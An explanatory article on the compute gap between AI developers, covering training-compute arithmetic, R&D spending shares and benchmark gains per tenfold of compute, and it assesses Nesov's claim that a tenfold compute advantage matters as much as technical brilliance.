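# The compute gap between AI developers and the claim that a tenfold advantage matters

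## Training compute and how developers' compute is compared

Compute is the arithmetic that computers do to train or run an AI model. Large AI models need enormous amounts of it, and some developers can afford far more than others. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $141 million in the twelve months to September 2025.

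The compute gap is the ratio between two developers' compute at a given date. People disagree about how large it must be to decide who reaches the frontier, the highest capability that any developer's model has shown so far. In February 2025 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, proposed that a hundredfold advantage is crucial, a tenfold one matters about as much as technical brilliance, and a threefold one does not matter. Testing such a rule requires a unit of compute, a reason for using ratios, and a decision about which compute to count.

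### FLOP, parameters and tokens

Engineers count compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. A language model consists mostly of such numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. The model reads text as tokens, fragments that are often a word or part of one. If it has N parameters and trains on D tokens, its training compute C is approximately

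C = 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting operations. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies incoming values by its parameters and sums the products. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations (4N), because each layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and another of the same size to pass the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, while running a finished model takes about 2N because it needs only the forward pass.

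The estimate leaves out part of the arithmetic for attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each token with earlier ones. That part grows with the length of the text in view, but it stays minor as long as the model's width (how many values it carries per token) is much larger than a twelfth of that length. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts were 1,024 tokens long. By their formula, a model 10,000 values wide that processes 120,000 tokens at once would need twice the forward arithmetic given by 2N. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N is the number of parameters used for each token.

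For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so its training used about 6 × 175 billion, or 1.05 trillion, FLOP per token. Epoch AI estimates that the whole run used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 286 billion tokens.

Converting FLOP into dollars takes two more assumptions. The Nvidia H800, a chip common among Chinese developers, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of that speed and that an hour on the chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. At 25 percent and $2 an hour, a run the size of GPT-3's would take about 337,000 chip-hours and cost about $670,000. Across the two ranges, the same run could cost anywhere from $360,000 to $1.7 million, so the gap between two developers in dollars can easily differ from their gap in FLOP.

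### Why the gap is a ratio

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for prediction error that falls as a model improves. When they chose the model size well for each compute budget, loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text divides into tokens. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and it does so from any starting point on the curve. Adding a fixed amount of compute has no such constant effect. Another 10²⁴ FLOP makes a run of 10²³ eleven times larger, and it makes a run of 10²⁶ one percent larger.

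Taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line, so researchers usually plot performance against the logarithm of compute. In base 10, Nesov's hundredfold, tenfold and threefold gaps have lengths of 2, 1 and about 0.48 on that axis.

The fit supports little more than that. It comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually because loss cannot reach zero. A lower loss also does not necessarily mean an improvement that users would notice, so the practical effect of a tenfold increase in compute needs separate evidence.

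Compute ratios can also be converted into time lags. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute trains at the scale the leader reached 17 to 20 months earlier. The conversion only works while growth is steady, and individual models stray from the trend. OpenAI increased training compute around a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation before GPT-5, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 broke this pattern.

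### Effective compute

A developer with better methods, such as a more efficient architecture or more careful data cleaning, can match a rival's model with a smaller training run. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the compute used by the efficiency of the methods relative to a fixed baseline. For example, if a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that would have required 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the baseline methods, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

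Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used on it. A developer with a tenth of the leader's hardware and methods three times as efficient therefore faces an effective gap of about 3.3 times. This calculation makes it possible to compare technical skill with a quantity of chips.

The efficiency factor is much harder to measure than the number of FLOP. It requires estimating how much compute the old methods would have needed for the same result, often by extrapolating from small runs. But a technique that cuts compute threefold in a small model may save more or less in a large one. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade, and everything else for the remaining third.

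### What goes into a training run

In pretraining, usually the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then refines the model through methods such as supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to how well it scores. Developers have relied on reinforcement learning in particular to make models reason at length before they answer.

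When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI, so a total in FLOP was a fair guide to what a model could do. Reasoning training made the total a less reliable guide. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o. Epoch's best guess is that o1 was GPT-4o with further training, and that the reasoning stage took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. Epoch argues that using that compute for more pretraining would hardly have changed the score. Two training runs that use the same amount of compute can therefore produce quite different models, and for a developer that is behind, the split between stages may matter as much as a modest difference in the total.

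The usual total also omits some of the compute used to develop the model. Epoch adds up pretraining and post-training compute. It excludes the compute used to produce synthetic data (text that another model generated for training), which for Microsoft's phi-4 was about a quarter of the pretraining compute. It also excludes the compute used for reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

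Distillation is the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT. When a follower distils from a leader's model, the follower's model benefits from some of the leader's compute, which the follower's FLOP count leaves out. Comparing only the two developers' training runs therefore overstates the gap in the compute that went into their models.

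### One run, all research, or the whole fleet

People use "the compute gap" for at least three different ratios. One compares single training runs, usually the final runs for each developer's largest models. Another compares research compute, which includes those final runs plus smaller-scale experiments, generating synthetic data, and training unreleased models. The broadest compares all the chips each developer uses, including those that answer customers' requests (inference).

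There was little evidence on what share of research compute goes to final training runs until January 2026, when MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed their spending on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released, assuming a one-quarter lag between spending and release. They then compared the results with Epoch's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The dollar figures for final runs below are calculated from their percentages.

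| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Share in final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax each spent most of the money on something other than the runs that produced released models, so the size of the gap depends on which spending is compared. OpenAI outspent MiniMax about 35 to 1 on research compute and about 15 to 1 on final runs. It outspent Z.ai about 23 to 1 on research compute and 18 to 1 on final runs. Z.ai spent about 50% more than MiniMax on research compute, but MiniMax seems to have spent slightly more on final runs. The choice of measure changes the gap between OpenAI and MiniMax by a factor of 2.4, which is close to the threefold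 difference that doesn't matter under Nesov's rule.

These ratios are all rough. The estimate for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the company's share in final runs drops to about 12 percent and OpenAI's lead in final runs widens to about 28 to 1. This overcorrects somewhat, because Denain and Wu could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the research total. The figure for Z.ai covers only the computing services it bought from others and omits its own hardware. The periods also differ, and because OpenAI's spending kept rising through 2025, a comparison over identical months would show it further ahead.

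Epoch AI took OpenAI's numbers from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was amortizing over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Assuming three years would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs to 8 percent. For GPT-4.5, Epoch assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost between $130 million and almost $1.2 billion. Large errors in these inputs would change the exact ratios, but final runs would still be a minority of the total.

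A share of spending differs from a gap in training runs in two further ways. Experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably take a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars. The totals in the table also add up every model released over about a year, so a developer that trains one large model can have the same total as a developer that trains six medium-sized ones, even though their largest runs are very different in size.

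It is unclear why the shares differ. A follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some experiments, so it should have more of its budget left for final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu decline to draw a conclusion from three companies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the entire chip fleets of five American developers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch derives the estimates from disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and its own study of data centres. It counts the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, while Google owns an enormous fleet and gives only part of it to Google DeepMind.

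Even when compute is counted by who uses it, some of it is hard to assign, because cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for it and booked a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* follows each company's accounting, so it includes the chips that serve these sales in Anthropic's total but leaves out chips doing similar work from OpenAI's.

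A developer's fleet limits how much compute it can use for training, but much of the fleet serves customers. OpenAI's spending for 2024 implies that nearly three-quarters of its compute went to research and development. Epoch estimates that the share was about half in 2025. If a fleet quadruples while the research share falls by that much, research compute grows to only about 2.7 times its earlier level. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research than OpenAI did in 2025, judging by Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent went on serving customers. At least 66 percent, partly by the outlet's own estimate, went on training, research and the staff's own use of Claude. If two developers had equal fleets, and one divided its compute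 as OpenAI did in 2025 and the other as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026, the second would have about 1.3 times as much research compute.

These ratios also need dates, because developers' spending on compute grows at different rates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts that growth in late 2026 at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If both rates held, a twofold lead in spending for OpenAI would disappear in under two and a half years.

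## Where the tenfold claim comes from and what it says

Nesov's rule comes from a discussion about who would first build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In a February 2025 LessWrong post, "Reflections on the state of the race to superintelligence", the writer assumed that the contenders were the organisations building the strongest chain-of-thought models, which reason at length before they answer. The writer listed seven: xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and a secret American project that might not exist. The writer put xAI first because of Elon Musk's political influence in Washington, not the quality of its models.

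Nesov objected in the comments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a technical milestone, and he did not see how "vibes" could show which company had an advantage. He wrote that a hundredfold advantage in compute "remains crucial", a tenfold one "matters as much as technical brilliance" and a threefold one "doesn't matter".

He introduced these three grades with "I think" and gave no derivation or data for them. He also did not say which kind of compute he meant, but his next answer suggests he was thinking of single training runs. When a reader asked how much OpenAI would gain from Stargate, its data-centre project, he replied that the foreseeable funding was perhaps $40 billion. That would pay for a one-gigawatt site able to train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

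Nesov wrote that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can catch up if its team is brilliant and the leader's is ordinary. People tend to shorten his rule to the claim that a tenfold advantage decides the race. That claim is stronger, because it implies that the follower would lose however good its team was. Nesov came closest to it when describing a hundredfold gap.

The difference affects what would count as evidence. A frontier model from a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would refute the shortened claim but fit Nesov's version, which is harder to refute because anyone can credit such a success to brilliance afterwards. Testing his version requires measuring developers' technical skill independently of how well their models turn out.

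### What Nesov concluded about particular developers

Nesov expected SSI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral to remain about ten times behind in compute in 2026. By his rule they could still compete, but only with much better technical work than their rivals. Google kept an advantage in compute. Nesov thought it probably had the most of any developer in principle, but he was unsure how much of it Google would use for training. Yet he judged that Google had not yet made the most capable model, only the cheapest ones for their level of capability.

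By June 2025 he was more pessimistic about small developers. In *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, he counted only five companies that were pursuing AGI and had enough compute to train frontier models: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. He put the cost of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024 and $35–45 billion in 2026. He called this barrier "increasingly insurmountable" for a company without impressive results to show investors.

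A reader asked whether SSI was still a contender. Nesov replied that it had recently raised $2 billion, about a twentieth of the cost of a frontier system for 2026. He had heard a rumour that SSI was working on test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from the task it is doing. He thought that if the method worked, SSI would plausibly get more compute or find a buyer. But competitors might learn of the idea or rediscover it, as they had with OpenAI's o1, and train more capable models while SSI was still building its data centre.

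This argument is much closer to the shortened claim. In the February comment, brilliance and a tenfold advantage in compute matter equally. In the June discussion, a brilliant idea gives a developer a lead only until it spreads, while a rival would need at least a year to build a comparable training system. The extent to which skill can offset a compute gap therefore depends partly on how long a developer can keep its methods secret.

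### The premises behind the grades

Nesov never set out an argument for the three grades, but his other writing suggests one with four premises:

1. A model's capability grows with the logarithm of the compute used to train it.
2. Increases of three to five times after GPT-4 brought only slight visible gains.
3. The difference between a brilliant team and an ordinary one is worth about a factor of ten in compute.
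4. Developers can build large training runs from ordinary chips, so money and the number of chips determine the gap.

The grades follow most directly from the value placed on skill, because more efficient methods shrink the gap in effective compute. Suppose a brilliant follower's methods are ten times as efficient as an ordinary leader's. A hundredfold gap in compute then shrinks to a tenfold effective gap, which still leaves the follower far behind. A tenfold gap disappears, and a threefold gap becomes a 3.3-fold lead for the follower.

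A logarithmic scale alone would not produce these grades, because no point on it marks where an advantage starts to matter. If two teams are equally skilled, the one with three times the compute still has an advantage, so the claim that a threefold lead "doesn't matter" depends on the separate observation that small increases are hard to notice.

#### Capability and the logarithm of compute

Nesov's comment grades advantages by ratio, which makes most sense if a model's intelligence grows roughly with the logarithm of compute, though the comment does not mention a logarithm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated such a relation in *Three Observations*, also in February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. Altman's version is broader than the one Nesov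 needs, because it implies that a developer could make up for a smaller training run by using more compute each time the model answers a question.

Altman argued that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for investment to stop growing soon. His conclusion fits poorly with the lowest grade. If he was right, even a threefold lead could be worth a great deal to the developer that held it. Altman had a commercial interest in the argument, since his company depended on investors to pay for larger runs.

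#### The small steps after GPT-4

Nesov (2024) made the observation about small steps two months before the comment, in a post titled *What o3 Becomes by 2028*. He wrote that he had seen no qualitative change in the best models since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that other developers had only caught up during 2024. He attributed this to nobody having used much more compute. He estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Until 2024, probably no training cluster had more than about 30,000 of the newer H100s, which could supply around 10²⁶ FLOP in four months. The models in use in 2023 and 2024 therefore had at most five times GPT-4's training compute.

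Nesov described this as a subjective impression, and benchmark results from the same period seem to show more improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks. Both better methods and more compute contributed to such gains, so the period does not isolate the effect of a threefold or fivefold increase in compute.

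Nesov expected larger increases in compute to have visible effects. In reply to a reader, he described the move from 30,000 to 100,000 H100s as a two- to fourfold step that was "not that far". He contrasted it with the one-gigawatt systems then under construction, which could train models with about 60 times the compute of those in use. To get that figure, he multiplied a threefold increase already under way by 5 for more chips, 2.5 for faster chips, and 1.5 for longer runs.

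In mid-2025 Nesov replied to another reader, who had argued that models with about ten times GPT-4's compute, such as xAI's Grok, were not impressive enough to justify another tenfold increase in spending on pretraining. Nesov said that some models released in 2024 had already used more compute than GPT-4, so the newest ones used only three to five times as much as their immediate predecessors. He thought a 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 was technically and financially possible in principle. That amounts to five to seven steps of this size, and he saw no way to estimate their combined effect from the slight gain of a single step.

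He also doubted that mid-2025 models showed what was possible with their developers' compute. The base models behind o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 were probably smaller than the best size for the compute available. GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 were probably closer to that size, but OpenAI had not released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, and Opus 4 had plausibly received little reasoning training.

Given the warning, the lowest grade, "doesn't matter", is consistent with the others only if it means that a threefold advantage is hard to notice, or that other differences between developers easily outweigh it. Two threefold increases make a ninefold one, which is almost enough to matter as much as technical brilliance, and four make an 81-fold one. If a threefold increase had no effect at all, these larger increases would have none either.

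#### Skill as a factor of ten

Nesov did not explain why brilliance should be worth a factor of ten. Amodei's account of how developers improve their methods makes the number at least conceivable. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds improvements that reduce the compute needed for a given result, many by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a rare few by about 10. A team could gain a tenfold advantage from one exceptional discovery, or from about thirteen small ones if their effects multiplied and its rivals had none of them.

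But Nesov himself doubts that most improvements accumulate in this way. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, his running thread of short posts, he argued that many methods stop helping as models grow or as developers begin to care about different abilities. He cited a comparison of the original Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with an improved version from six years later. The improvements had about the same effect as using five times as much compute. The comparison left out mixture-of-experts designs, so the full gain was larger. Even so, if the whole field gained so little from architecture in six years, a tenfold difference between two teams working at the same time would probably have to come largely from other work, such as better data or reinforcement learning.

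#### Ordinary chips and the role of money

In the February comment, Nesov also discussed whether larger training runs need better chips. To use more chips on one run, a developer generally increases the batch size, the amount of data the model processes between two updates of its parameters. Above the critical batch size, a further increase saves little time and wastes compute. Nesov claimed that this limit rises fast enough as language models scale up for developers to keep adding chips. Better chips would then not be strictly necessary for larger runs, though he estimated that they would reduce both cost and power use severalfold.

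If so, a developer with inferior chips can still train at the frontier by buying more of them, provided it can pay. Nesov also estimated that higher spending contributed more to recent growth than gains in compute per dollar did. In his shortform thread, he calculated that the compute of a frontier training system had grown about 14-fold in two years, with its cost growing about sixfold and compute per dollar about 2.2-fold.

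Nesov was less confident about ordinary chips both before and after the comment. In December 2024 he worried that H100s, which usually share their fastest connections in groups of only eight, forced developers to use batches that were too large, and he thought this might explain some of their difficulties in scaling up. By June 2025 he saw a further constraint in reinforcement learning, where a model must generate many attempts at tasks. A large model generates text much more slowly if it has to be spread over many small groups of chips, and adding more such groups does little to help. He had already conceded in the February comment that good chips "help enormously" with inference. His claim that having more chips can make up for having worse ones therefore applies mainly to pretraining.

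### Other versions of the tenfold threshold

Several other writers have singled out a factor of ten, but most of them meant the increase from one model to the next. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school, who studies the use of AI, wrote in *Scaling* (September 2024) that a much more capable model needs about ten times the data and computing power of the one before. This does not mean that a rival with a tenth of the compute cannot compete, since that rival may be only one generation behind.

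Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI staff as saying that the hundredfold increase in compute between whole GPT numbers was a deliberate convention. On a logarithmic scale, half a number, as from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, therefore represents a tenfold increase. In notes that appear in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy likewise wrote that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. He found the improvement limited, and recalled that clear examples of GPT-4 outperforming GPT-3.5 had also been hard to find at first. His experience suggests that even a tenfold increase in pretraining compute can be hard to notice in casual use.

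Nesov's comment most resembles Amodei's essay, published weeks earlier. To illustrate how capability scales, Amodei imagined that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million 40 percent, and one costing $100 million 60 percent. He suggested that another factor of ten may separate an undergraduate's skill from a PhD's. He treated smaller gaps as minor. DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, according to press reports. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and concluded that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than they were.

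Amodei and Nesov agree that a factor of two or three is small and a factor of ten is large, but they measure different things. Amodei's tenfold step is an increase in what one developer spends on training, and he judges it by the capability gained. His two- to threefold gap is between whole chip fleets. On his imagined scale, a threefold increase in spending would still add nearly ten percentage points. He also had reasons to play down DeepSeek's disadvantage. He ran a competing company and was arguing that DeepSeek's success did not show that American export controls on chips had failed. That success was less surprising if DeepSeek already had plenty of chips.

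Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates, with wide error bars, that a tenfold increase in effective compute is equivalent to about one standard deviation of human ability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) uses a tenfold gap between rivals to test whether developers with little compute can catch up. New methods narrow such a gap only if the developer with less compute benefits more, because equal efficiency gains leave the ratio at ten.

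## What three, ten and a hundred times more compute buy

Kaplan and colleagues' power law relates compute to loss, but a compute advantage over a rival matters only if it makes a model more capable. Several researchers have estimated how much extra compute raises test scores or lengthens the tasks a model can finish. Their estimates all rise with the logarithm of compute, as Nesov's first premise requires, but some rise much more steeply than others.

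### Test scores

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 by their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They corrected each score for lucky guesses and converted it to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. For a score s between 0 and 1,

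log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

Converting scores to log-odds helps because log-odds can keep rising as scores approach their limit of 100 percent. A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90 percent has log-odds of 2.2.

They then estimated the effect of compute with a regression that had separate terms for the developer and the release period, to avoid attributing the effect of better methods to compute. Ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. A gap of size r adds 0.79 × log₁₀(r), which is 0.38 for a threefold gap and 1.58 for a hundredfold one. If a follower scores 50 percent, a leader should score about 59 percent with three times the follower's compute, 69 percent with ten times and 83 percent with a hundred times. The same advantages add fewer percentage points near the top of the scale. A tenfold advantage raises a score of 90 percent only to 95 percent, although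 that halves the number of wrong answers.

The coefficient has a standard error of 0.19, so the 95 percent range for the score of a leader with ten times the compute runs from about 60 to 76 percent. The coefficient also varies with model size. Among 122 models from ten major developers, it was 1.10 for the half trained with less compute and 0.47 for the half trained with more. With a coefficient of 0.47, leads of three, ten and a hundred times would produce scores of only 56, 61 and 72 percent. Companies at the frontier all train large models, so these lower scores probably better describe the competition between them.

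Compute is also hardest to know for large proprietary models. Mertens and colleagues took figures for 16 models from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates where developers disclose little. Their data put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, at an eighth of that, as the largest known training run. If the estimates for the biggest models are too high, the true slope among them is steeper than 0.47. The sample also excludes reasoning models, because the data did not cover the compute they use while reasoning.

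Older estimates measured the gain in percentage points. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found a gain of about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond for models beyond 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, he found about 17 points, with much more scatter. These estimates are now out of date. They left out many of the best models of the time, including o1, for lack of compute estimates, and newer models were already outscoring older ones trained with the same compute. A linear trend in percentage points also cannot continue for long, because two tenfold increases from o1's 77 percent on GPQA Diamond would give an impossible score of 101 percent.

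### Human ability and task length

Redwood Research based its estimate of about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute on comparisons between models and human exam candidates. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain is 1.2, and Redwood guesses that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times GPT-3.5's effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds between 0.8 and 1.2. On a programming contest and a mathematics contest, o1 beat o1-preview by about one standard deviation, and o3 beat o1 by about the same margin. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times o1's compute, but the increase from o1-preview to o1 is a guess.

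In a profession of two million people, a gain of half a standard deviation, roughly the value of a threefold compute gap, takes someone from the middle of the field to about rank 630,000. A gain of one standard deviation takes them to about rank 300,000, and two to about rank 50,000. Redwood's preferred estimate is 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold step in compute, and the same step would also allow three times as many copies of the model, each running 1.25 times as fast. Other analogies gave higher estimates. The relation between brain size and IQ suggested 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold step, and the training of the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggested 2 to 4.

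The effect of more compute is easier to picture as a change in task length. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long skilled people take to do it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. A LessWrong post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compared METR's results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The line had a slope of 0.694 on logarithmic axes, which means that ten times more compute went with tasks about five times longer (10^0.694 ≈ 5).

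The "kind of" in the title is justified because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the line doesn't separate their effects. Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model, used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but can handle much longer tasks. The line accounts for 73 percent of the variation, and a line through four GPT models alone gives a factor of 3.2 for each tenfold increase in compute.

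Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, kept methods nearly constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They found a slope of 0.454, so tenfold compute multiplies task length by about 2.8. The evidence is thin because they inferred most of the task lengths from benchmark scores, and they tested the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The gains also level off among the largest models. That may be partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters varied with size. Adjusting for this improved the fit, but some of the levelling off remained.

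The better estimate for two rivals who know the same methods is 2.8. The factor of five applies to a single developer that obtains ten times the compute while its methods also improve.

| Measure | 3× | 10× | 100× | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro score, starting from 50%, all models | 59% | 69% | 83% | Mertens and colleagues |
| The same, larger models of major developers | 56% | 61% | 72% | Mertens and colleagues |
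| Human ability, in standard deviations (effective compute) | about 0.5 | 1 to 1.2 | 2 to 2.4 | Redwood Research |
| Task length, better methods mixed in | 2.1 times | 5 times | 24 times | *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* |
| Task length, methods fixed | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | Whitfill and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond, 2025 slope | +6 points | +12 points | +24 points | Denain |
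| MATH Level 5, 2025 slope | +8 points | +17 points | +34 points | Denain |

The columns for 3× and 100× are calculated from the tenfold estimates and assume that the slope stays the same throughout.

### Whether a tenfold step still buys as much

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, argues that each tenfold increase in pretraining now brings less practical benefit than it used to, though he accepts that loss may keep falling along the old curve. He suggests that developers may have already trained on all the books, so any further data would be mostly Reddit comments.

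In Ord's view, the scale of pretraining no longer determined who had the best model. His main example is GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and which OpenAI soon withdrew. He also notes that xAI had scaled up the most but had, by his reckoning, only about the fifth-best model. Almost three years after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice as much training compute as GPT-4.

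*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each of 179 models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. The best models were improving by 0.55 a year, so the difference equals about eleven months of progress. That is a respectable gain, but two years of better methods also contributed to it, so the tenfold increase in compute alone must have contributed less.

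OpenAI got as much from a step that took far less training compute. On the same scale, o1 is 0.51 above GPT-4o. If o1 was GPT-4o with further training, as Epoch AI guesses, that gain took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining, plus extra compute for every answer. Epoch AI finds a similar contrast in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to newer data. Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Overall progress continued, but most of it no longer came from larger pretraining runs.

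Ord is pessimistic about reinforcement learning too. He read from an OpenAI chart that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised o1's score on a mathematics competition from about 33 to 66 percent, while a hundredfold increase in the compute used for each answer raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. The training gain is about 0.7 in log-odds per tenfold increase, close to the 0.79 for pretraining measured on MMLU-Pro, though the tests are too different for the comparison to be very informative. Ord's stronger argument is that the early increases added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning began at around 1 percent of it. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the compute for the whole run by 5.5.

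One reply comes from Nesov's doubts about mid-2025 models. If developers kept their base models small because large ones cost too much to serve, and never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, then nobody had yet seen what a large base model could do with thorough reasoning training. Ord sees the cost of serving as part of why pretraining stalled and does not accept it as a defence. He has a point when a developer is deciding what to do with ten times its rival's chips, since a model too expensive to offer to customers brings little advantage. But his argument then depends on the price of serving, which better hardware can lower.

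Mertens and colleagues let the slope of their regression differ between three periods and obtained 0.64, 0.77 and 0.80, with no statistically significant change. This is only weak evidence against Ord, because the uncertainty is wide enough to include a fall of about a third, the data end in March 2025, and the low slope for large models favors his view.

On a logarithmic scale, if each tenfold step in compute is worth half of what it was, a hundredfold gap is worth what a tenfold gap used to be, and a tenfold gap is worth what a 3.2-fold gap used to be. Ord could therefore accept the form of Nesov's rule and still expect every boundary between its grades to have moved.

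### From a gap to a delay

The conversion of a compute gap into a time lag follows a simple formula. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, a follower with 1/r of that compute is where the leader was some months ago:

months behind = 12 × ln(r) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a threefold gap equals about 8 months of growth, a tenfold gap about 17 months, and a hundredfold gap about 34 months.

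These are delays in compute. The delay in capability is the same only if the follower's methods are as old as its compute. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, the rate Redwood Research also assumes. A follower that uses the latest methods is then about 5 months behind with a threefold gap in compute, about 10 with a tenfold gap, and about 20 with a hundredfold gap. For the tenfold gap, access to current methods shortens the delay by about seven months.

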